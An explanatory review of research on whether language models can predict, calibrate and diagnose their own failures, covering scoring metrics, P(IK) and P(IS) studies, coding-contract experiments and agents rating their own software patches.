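# Whether language models can predict and diagnose their own failures

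## What it means for a model to foresee or explain a failure

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Large models now solve hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, which raises the question of whether skill at solving problems brings skill at knowing when and why one fails. The second skill is usually called metacognition, a term from psychology. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), divides it into monitoring (judging how a task is going or will go) and control (changing plan or effort in response).

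Whether models can predict their own failures matters more as people give them longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes one use for such predictions. A software team could send work with a low estimated chance of success to human reviewers and accept the rest automatically. If the estimates are poor, the team would accept faulty work without review.

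Some terms recur in this research. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, often at length, before it answers. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, and its trajectory is the full record of those steps. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, scored the same way each time so that researchers can compare models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset.

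### Whose failure, and what to do about it

The failure may be the model's own, such as a mistake in the answer it has just given or in the code it is about to write. It may be in another model that somebody is about to train, where the task is to predict how a dataset will affect that model's behaviour. Or it may be in an outside system such as a cloud service, where the task is root cause analysis, which means finding the original fault behind the visible symptoms. An engineer can be good at finding faults in other people's servers without knowing how often she makes mistakes herself. Similarly, a model that finds the mistaken step in another model's trajectory has shown that it can read trajectories well, which is useful but is not evidence of self-knowledge.

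The model's role also varies. It can predict a failure by giving a probability of success, diagnose a failure that has already happened by naming the cause, or act, for instance by declining the task, spending more effort on it or restarting the broken service.

Experiments suggest that predicting a failure, diagnosing it and correcting it are separate abilities. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), nine models rated their confidence before and after reasoning about each of 100 test items. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, but none of the models consistently reasoned longer when its confidence was low. In *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark built from an Indian engineering entrance examination, models that read both text and images detected errors in 52.9% of cases on average and corrected only 8% of the errors they had detected. GPT-5 had the lowest detection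 rate (21.9%) and the highest correction rate (20.8%).

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) separates in-advance confidence, which a model states before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it states once it has produced an answer. After-the-fact estimates can draw on the attempt itself, so good ones do not establish that a model can foresee its failures.

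### Scoring a set of predictions

Suppose a model estimates its chances of success on four coding tasks as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then succeeds on the first and third and fails on the other two.

Overconfidence is the mean prediction minus the actual success rate. The mean here is 0.75 and the success rate 0.5, so overconfidence is 0.25.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 0.8 should succeed. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins, measure the gap between mean prediction and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. With two bins, the two higher predictions average 0.85 and the two lower ones average 0.65, and one task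 in each pair succeeds. The gaps are 0.35 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.25. With four bins of one prediction each, the ECE would be 0.45, so it depends on the binning. Four predictions are also far too few for a real estimate.

Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher predictions than failures, whatever the exact numbers are. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The example has four pairs of one success and one failure. The success at 0.9 ranks above both failures, and the success at 0.7 ranks above the failure at 0.6 but below the one at 0.8. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

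The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here that is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.275. Lower is better, and a forecaster who knew nothing and always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The model therefore did worse than a constant guess on this measure while ranking the tasks better than chance. Taking 0.25 off every prediction leaves the ranking alone and repairs most of the damage:

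| Predictions | Overconfidence | ECE (two bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.275 |
| 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The constant guess is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. The original predictions are inaccurate as probabilities, but their ranking is still useful, since dropping the lowest-ranked task would raise the success rate from one half to two thirds. However, accepting every task with a prediction above 0.5 would mean accepting all four, half of which would fail.

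Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the underlying task, so a model with a higher AUROC than another is not necessarily better at self-monitoring. Psychologists have measures that correct for task ability, but these usually need questions with a constrained set of answers and are hard to extend to open-ended work.

### Why foresight might come with reasoning, and why it might not

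One reason for optimism is that reasoning models try alternatives, check results and abandon false starts in writing, and each of these steps gives some evidence of how likely the answer is to be right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Greater accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its counterpart, but its ECE was 0.037 lower and its AUROC 0.078 higher.

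Yoon and colleagues also looked for the cause. They cut the reasoning short at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their reasoning went on, but non-reasoning models showed no such trend. Removing the exploration and backtracking made calibration significantly worse, while instructing a model to reason explicitly about its own confidence helped only a little. The benefit seems to come from working on the problem, and the models gave all of these confidences after attempting it.

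The case against expecting a model to predict its own failures is that knowing how to solve a problem is not enough to predict whether one will solve it. The prediction also takes something like a record of one's own error rates on similar problems. A clerk can know how to add a column of figures without knowing that she makes a mistake in one column out of twenty. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, which contains much more information about what people find difficult than about where that particular model goes wrong.

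Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found a pattern that fits this worry. They had 20 models say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident about an item and another was not, the confident one was barely more likely to do better, and this small advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences in overall success rates. Graded probabilities might carry more information than a yes or no, but Moran and Whiting avoided them because models from different companies use such scales differently.

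The reasoning models' written reasoning showed that, when asked whether they could solve a math problem, they began solving it, so mathematics only looked like an exception. Barkan and colleagues had the same difficulty with short coding tasks, so they turned reasoning off. On longer tasks, which a model cannot complete in its reasoning, they found that reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models.

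Little evidence supports some researchers' suggestion that better reasoning harms self-monitoring. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which long reasoning made self-assessment harder, but that study used only digit-manipulation tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, at first reported that the more accurate of four models monitored themselves less efficiently. He then found that his automatic marking treated answers of different lengths unequally. After he corrected this, the inverse relation weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other, and he withdrew the claim.

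### An early test: the probability that "I know"

Much of the later work starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. This match, called calibration, improved with model size, but replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both calibration and accuracy. Larger models were also more accurate, but across the many tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy on a task and calibration on it.

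The team then had models judge their own written answers. After a model produced an answer, a new prompt showed the model that answer and asked whether it was true. The probability the model assigned to "true", which the team named P(True), measures its confidence after answering. A language model usually cannot tell whether it wrote the text in its prompt, so this check is close to judging someone else's answer. P(True) was useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, especially when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

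For foresight the relevant quantity is P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model gives before any answer exists. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from the model, with some randomness so that the answers varied. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They added a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a probability, and fine-tuned the whole model together with it. The 52-billion-parameter model gave these results, each cell showing AUROC and then the Brier score:

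| Test questions | Training on trivia only | Training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Short Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to solve them, but the probabilities it gave were poor. On story completion it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was far worse than that of a constant 0.5. Training on a broader set of tasks improved the results on every task, including word problems, which neither training set contained. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also responded to information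 in the prompt. Putting the relevant Wikipedia article before an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%.

Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for anybody. To check, they took two models of equal size trained on different data and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B averaged 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Some of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but the difference was only about six percentage points. Such a signal also doesn't establish privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an equally informed observer would lack, because a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without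 inspecting its internal activity, as Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

In a follow-up, *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. But on topics far from the training data, the trained models' confidence mostly tracked how consistently they would choose the same option. Consistency is a fair guide to accuracy except when a model consistently chooses a wrong answer, and in those cases the trained models' confidence was much too high.

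All these experiments concern only questions, short pieces of working or single functions. Kaddour and colleagues have since extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". It estimates the chance that a whole trajectory of file edits, commands and test runs will end in a working repair. This estimate has to allow for mistakes the agent could make at later steps, in code it may not have read yet.

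## Predicting success on coding tasks before and during the work

Coding tasks are useful for studying self-prediction because automatic tests can show whether an attempt succeeded. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success once before a short task, then in a series of estimates with money at stake, and finally after every step of a long code repair.

### One estimate before a short task

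The short tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python problems. The researchers showed a model each problem, told it not to write a solution, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They warned the model in the prompt that a later failure would be a very serious mistake, but did not tell it to avoid overconfidence. Separately, they had the model write the code and ran the tests.

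The models had to reply with only a percentage, and the researchers switched reasoning off so that no model could solve the problem before giving its estimate. However, this meant testing reasoning models without the feature that distinguishes them from other models.

The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. All of them were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

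To see whether more capable models predict their own success better, the researchers ordered the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in ability, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure. The Claude models' AUROC started low, and most of them ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did.

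### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor whose goal was to maximize profit. It received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. Code that passed every test earned $1, and code that failed any test cost $1. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result. All earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

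If p is the true chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

E = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Declining earns nothing, so a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept when p is above 0.5. With a reward r and a penalty c, the cut-off becomes c / (r + c). A $3 penalty and a $1 reward would raise it to 0.75.

A model can only use its own estimate of p. Suppose it estimates 0.7 for contracts on which its true chance of success is 0.4. It calculates an expected profit of 40 cents per contract, so it accepts them, but it loses an average of 20 cents on each. It applied the rule correctly and lost money because its estimate was too high.

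Barkan and colleagues fixed the true success rate at one half. They used 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, though two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed a few replacement tasks. Each trial had nine tasks, and the 512 trials covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks (2⁹ = 512) once. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, the same as one that declines every contract, while a model with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract. Because every order occurs once, a model can learn from its earlier results that it will fail about half the contracts, but it can't use them to predict whether it will succeed at the next one.

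This selection also means that all the models solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks. A model could therefore separate the solved tasks from the failed ones by general difficulty alone, so good ranking would not be enough to show that it can judge its own abilities.

An invented example shows how much the cut-off matters. A model can solve five of ten contracts. It estimates a 0.9 chance of success on four contracts it can solve and one it can't, and 0.7 on the other five. Its AUROC is 0.8, which is fairly good, and its average estimate, also 0.8, implies a profit of $6.

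| Rule | Accepted | Solved | Failed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept above 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | $0 |
| Accept above 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | $3 |
| Perfect foresight | 5 | 5 | 0 | $5 |

The estimates are the same in the first two rows. Under the standard rule, the model accepts every task, so its ability to rank them goes unused.

GPT-4.1 behaved much like this in an earlier analysis by the same team, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025). In that analysis, the researchers decided which contracts the model would accept by applying a cut-off to its estimates. With the standard cut-off of 0.5, GPT-4.1 would have accepted every contract and earned nothing. When they chose the cut-off from its actual record, it earned about 10 cents per contract. This correction helped only when the mix of contracts was neither very easy nor very hard for the model. Outside that range, no model did better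 than accepting contracts at random.

### Which models learned from failing

In the nine-contract experiment, some models corrected themselves. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50%, the rate that perfect foresight would produce. Its profits rose, even though its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and its AUROC did not improve.

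A model that accepted half the contracts at random would earn nothing on average. Sonnet 3.5 could already rank tasks somewhat better than chance, and it began to make a profit from that ability once it declined the tasks to which it gave lower estimates of success.

GPT-4.1's ranking improved slightly over the nine contracts, but it kept accepting almost as many as before, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved the most, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Several smaller models became worse at ranking as they gained experience. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after failing half of the contracts they had seen, all the models still estimated their chance of success at above 0.5 on average.

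The team also checked whether the decisions followed the stated estimates. They grouped the contracts by the model's running profit and, in each group, looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. That single cut-off predicted nearly every decision in its group. The cut-offs were generally above 0.5, which economists call risk aversion. A model that is indifferent at 0.8 treats a lost dollar as four times as important as a gained one, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. This caution partly offsets inflated estimates. It also explains how a small drop in confidence could cut acceptance sharply.

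Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates, and the consistent cut-offs support this. They also derived a utility function for each model, which measures how much the model values each level of profit, and found that utility always rose with profit. This finding adds little evidence, because their formula produces a rising function from any cut-offs between 0 and 1.

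The format may also have made the decisions look more consistent. The model wrote its percentage and then its decision on the same line, so the number was already in its context when it decided. The prompt also included an instruction to decline any contract the model was not confident about, which may explain some of the risk aversion.

### A new estimate after every step

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. The researchers excluded one task because of a technical fault. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each of which ran a command or some Python code. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told it in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than success. They could leave reasoning on for these longer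 tasks. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, including two reasoning models from each company.

Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks, measured by AUROC, instead improved early and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, two repairs might both start with an estimated 0.6 chance of success. If the one that will succeed reaches 0.9 within ten calls while the other is at 0.65, the estimates distinguish them. If the failing repair has also reached 0.9 by the time the agent submits it, the estimates no longer do. One possible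 reason confidence rises on failing tasks is that the agent still accumulates edits and completed steps, which look like progress.

When an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward, so the estimates at every step cover the same tasks. The decline is therefore not a result of easy tasks dropping out.

The OpenAI models did better at this. All except GPT-5.1 with reasoning ranked the tasks better as they progressed. Several Sonnet models also recovered when they looked back at their submitted work. Reviewing a finished patch is a separate skill, though, which Kaddour and colleagues tested in newer agents. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submission than after their first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

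Reasoning models were no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and ranking. The gains that Yoon and colleagues found came after a model had worked through a whole question, while an agent a few calls into a repair still has most of the work ahead. This timing cannot fully explain why the results differ, because the reasoning models had no clear advantage after submission either. The comparison also included only four reasoning models, and the two from Anthropic were limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens (word fragments).

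Being better at the task did not help much either. The models that fixed more problems were typically no better at ranking them, and GPT-4o, the only one that clearly became less overconfident, was the weakest of the ten. The experiment included no human programmers, so it does not show whether people would have predicted their own results any better.

### Terminal tasks and the effect of size

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three newer models on terminal tasks, where an agent types commands to configure systems, process data or repair software. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work.

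Each model estimated its probability of success from the task description alone, before starting the task. The researchers averaged five such estimates per task and compared the average with the model's success rate across up to 32 attempts, a better measure than a single pass or fail. The two benchmarks were TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. In the table, the predicted rate equals the success rate plus the overconfidence.

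| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Predicted rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

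GLM-5.2, the large model, was clearly the least overconfident, mostly because it solved more tasks. On TBLite, the three models' predicted success rates were within 9 points of each other, while their actual rates were up to 31 points apart, and GLM-5.2's estimates were not lower than those of the small models. Tmax-9B was 16 points less overconfident than the model it came from, and about 13 of those points were likewise due to a higher success rate. A higher success rate also limits how overconfident a model can be, since one that solves 73% of tasks cannot overestimate itself by more than 27 points.

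On a task that required work on a server that checks login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were not uniformly high, however. On a task that involved registering a machine-learning model, it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. All three models also lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, though by less than their success rates fell.

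On TBLite, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. As probabilities, all three models' estimates were therefore worse than a constant forecast, though GLM-5.2's were only slightly worse. Subtracting each model's overconfidence from all its estimates would bring the scores to roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, close to those of the constant forecasts.

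These results are consistent with Barkan and colleagues' findings about size. Their main negative finding concerned discrimination, and Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROC, which measures it. A model can become less overconfident by solving more tasks without getting better at predicting which ones it will solve. Three models, two of them closely related, are also too few to establish a trend with size. Barkan and colleagues compared models within three families and found falling overconfidence in only one.

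Other work has also found useful discrimination alongside poor calibration. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had four older models predict yes-or-no outcomes from rows of survey, financial, medical and other data. For GPT-4o-mini, the median AUROC across datasets was 0.72, which is useful, but the median calibration error (ECE) was 0.24, which is large. Often a model's probabilities on a dataset were all too high or all too low, but their order was still informative. These predictions were about the data, and when the researchers asked models to predict their own performance on a whole dataset, the answers were comparatively unreliable.

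If an agent's estimates are too high but still rank tasks well, its user needs only a record of past results to choose a better cut-off, as with GPT-4.1's contracts. No cut-off will help much if the ranking is poor.

### Mixed tasks, and acting on self-knowledge

Real tasks usually require several skills at once, which makes prediction harder. If a model has a 70% chance on each of two independent parts, its chance of getting both right is only 49%. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark by an independent researcher, tested 16 models on combinations of skills from eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning, facts and social situations. On 112 tasks that each combined two domains, every model reported an average confidence above 73% but was right less than 54% of the time.

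Wang summarizes this with an error measure that subtracts a model's error in one domain from its error on the combined task. The values, from 0.43 to 0.76, are hard to interpret because, if each task's outcome counts as either 0 or 1, even a perfectly calibrated model that says 50% is off by 0.5 every time. Comparing confidence directly with accuracy gives better evidence that the models were overconfident.

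Wang then tested whether models use self-knowledge when they decide what to do. Each task had two parts from different domains, and for each part the model could answer, use a tool or pass the question on. He called a domain weak for a model if the model's measured accuracy there was below its own median. He counted how often a model answered a part from a weak domain by itself and got it wrong.

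| Condition | Confident failures in weak domains |
|---|---|
| No information about itself | 60.0% |
| Given its own scores by domain | 60.5% |
| Given its scores and told how to use them | 51.4% |
| An outside program decides, using the scores | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores had no effect. The instruction had a modest but statistically significant benefit, although Wang calls only outside control effective in his summary. The large drop in the last row comes mostly from how he counts failures. He counts a failure only if the model answered by itself, and the outside program is there to stop the model from doing that in domains where it is weak.

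Overall success is a fairer test of the outside program. About 39% of the parts it handed to people and tools were ones the model would not have failed. When those people and tools were right about half the time, as in Wang's sample, overall success rose from 37% to 47%. This gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the fall in confident failures suggests.

Wang also reports that calibration did not improve with size among three Llama models. He measured calibration there as the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and when it doesn't. That difference is a poor measure of whether the model's confidence was right.

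The 16 models were mostly older ones with open weights, and none came from the Claude family, whose Sonnet models learned most from the contracts. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) tested 20 models, some of them newer. Five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 for agreement between confidence and accuracy. Newer models may therefore monitor themselves better on short test items, although this kind of measure can also give high scores to models that are confident and usually right. No model led on all six of the battery's tracks.

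Wang concludes that models have some self-knowledge but fail to act on it. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models acted consistently on their estimates, but the estimates were wrong. These findings appear to conflict, but Wang identifies weak domains from measured accuracy, not from the model's estimates about itself. His measure therefore counts a mistake as a failure to act on self-knowledge even when the model answered because it wrongly expected to succeed.

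One of Wang's comparisons suggests that the estimates were a large part of the problem. He simulated a rule that skipped the 48.4% of parts on which the models were least confident, and it cut confident failures in weak domains by 49.8%. Skipping the same share at random would have cut them by about 48.4%.

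## Agents judging whether their own software patches work

When an agent writes a software patch, the most convenient reviewer is often another copy of the same model. Kaddour and colleagues tested such reviewers on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. The three models also estimated the chance that their own attempts would succeed.

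### What the judge could see

The models estimated P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". For a model M and a task t,

P(IS) = P(an agent built on M succeeds at t | what the judge has seen)

The same model wrote and judged each patch, but the judge was a separate agent with its own instructions, and it knew only what the researchers showed it about the work. The "I" therefore refers to the model, not the agent that wrote the patch. Using one model for both jobs let the researchers compare the effects of different information without also comparing models of different ability.

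| When the judge gave its estimate | What it received |
|---|---|
| Before the work | The task description and the original code |
| During the work | The trajectory so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |
| After the work | The task description, the patch and the patched code |
| After the work, looking for bugs | The same, with instructions to find problems before estimating |

All the judges could read files, search the code and look through its version history. They had read-only access, so they could not check a patch by running tests. Agents in everyday use can often run a project's tests, and might judge better with the results.

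### Overconfidence before and after the work

Each cell below shows the average predicted success rate and then the AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

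When judging the finished patch, the models overestimated their success rate by 38 percentage points (GPT), 55 points (Gemini) and 34 points (Claude). All nine Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that always estimating 50% would score. They ranged from 0.26 for Claude when it looked for bugs to 0.77 for Gemini when it made its estimate before starting work.

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3. With the estimates made after a standard review, a team that accepted every patch rated at least 0.7 would have accepted 72% of the failed ones.

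All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, but the difference is not statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Kaddour and colleagues call it suggestive that the difference is in the same direction for all three models. However, if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier estimate about one time in eight. Gemini's result also adds very little evidence, because its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room for ranking.

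Surprisingly, the judges did not clearly improve once they had a patch to examine. Plausible code may distract them from the difficulty of the task. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the judge gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, without being able to look it up. After seeing the patch, the judge raised its estimate to 82% because the logic looked sensible, but the patch failed.

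### Doubt during the work

The judges became less confident as the agents worked. Between the 25% and 75% marks, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment instead became more confident as they worked, but those agents rated their own work after each tool call.

Lower estimates reduced the overconfidence, and Claude's average ended 10 points below its actual success rate. But estimates fell for successful and failed attempts alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within about 5 points of each other. Claude's estimates fell a little more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT's AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although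 the size of the drop in its estimates was not significantly related to the outcome.

Stopping an attempt whenever the judge became doubtful would therefore have ended many attempts that were going to succeed. Claude's confidence recovered from 17% at the 75% mark to 61% for the completed patch. The patch may have looked better because it shows only the result, without the missing pieces and abandoned ideas visible in a partial trajectory.

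### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

A reviewer asked whether a patch is correct tends to list the patch's good points and seldom tries to break it. Asking the reviewer to find bugs directs its attention to cases the patch may have missed.

One patch to Open Library, an online book catalogue, was supposed to make an extra book identifier appear in search results. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The standard reviewer noted that this matched how the program handled similar identifiers, and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that the function that assembles the results would still leave the identifier out. It estimated a 25% chance of success, and the patch failed.

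The instruction does not always help this much. For another faulty patch, the estimates were 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% after it, and the bug-finding reviewer still gave 85%. The extra search also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

Looking for bugs lowered the average estimate for every model. When most patches fail, any general reduction in confidence improves calibration, even if the reviewer gets no better at telling faulty patches from working ones. To separate a general drop in confidence from better detection of faulty patches, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for patches that passed and patches that failed.

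| Model | Fall for passing patches | Fall for failing patches | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT simply became less confident about everything. A cheaper way to get this effect is Platt scaling, which uses past results to choose two numbers, a and b, and replaces each estimate s with

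p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Platt scaling gave GPT's standard reviews a calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews. It did not improve GPT's ability to tell working patches from failing ones. The AUROC stays at 0.58 because Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the order of the estimates unchanged.

Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on faulty patches than on correct ones, as would happen if the reviewers were finding real bugs. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so any improvement in telling faulty patches from correct ones is unconfirmed.

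Asking several models would not have solved the problem either. Before starting work, the three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When instructed to find bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

### Whether models favour their own patches

The agents could be overconfident because they judge their own work leniently. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT and Gemini, but not Claude, judge each other's patches as well as their own, with 25 patches in each comparison.

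| Judge | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so both judges may simply have noticed that its patches were better. The 4-point difference between the judges is too small to establish self-preference with 25 patches. Both judges were also overconfident about the other model's patches, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of their overconfidence.

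Models probably cannot recognize their own code either. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to short Python tasks, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written them. Balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on its own code and on other models' code) was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own solutions when judging quality, but the preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and similar style cues.

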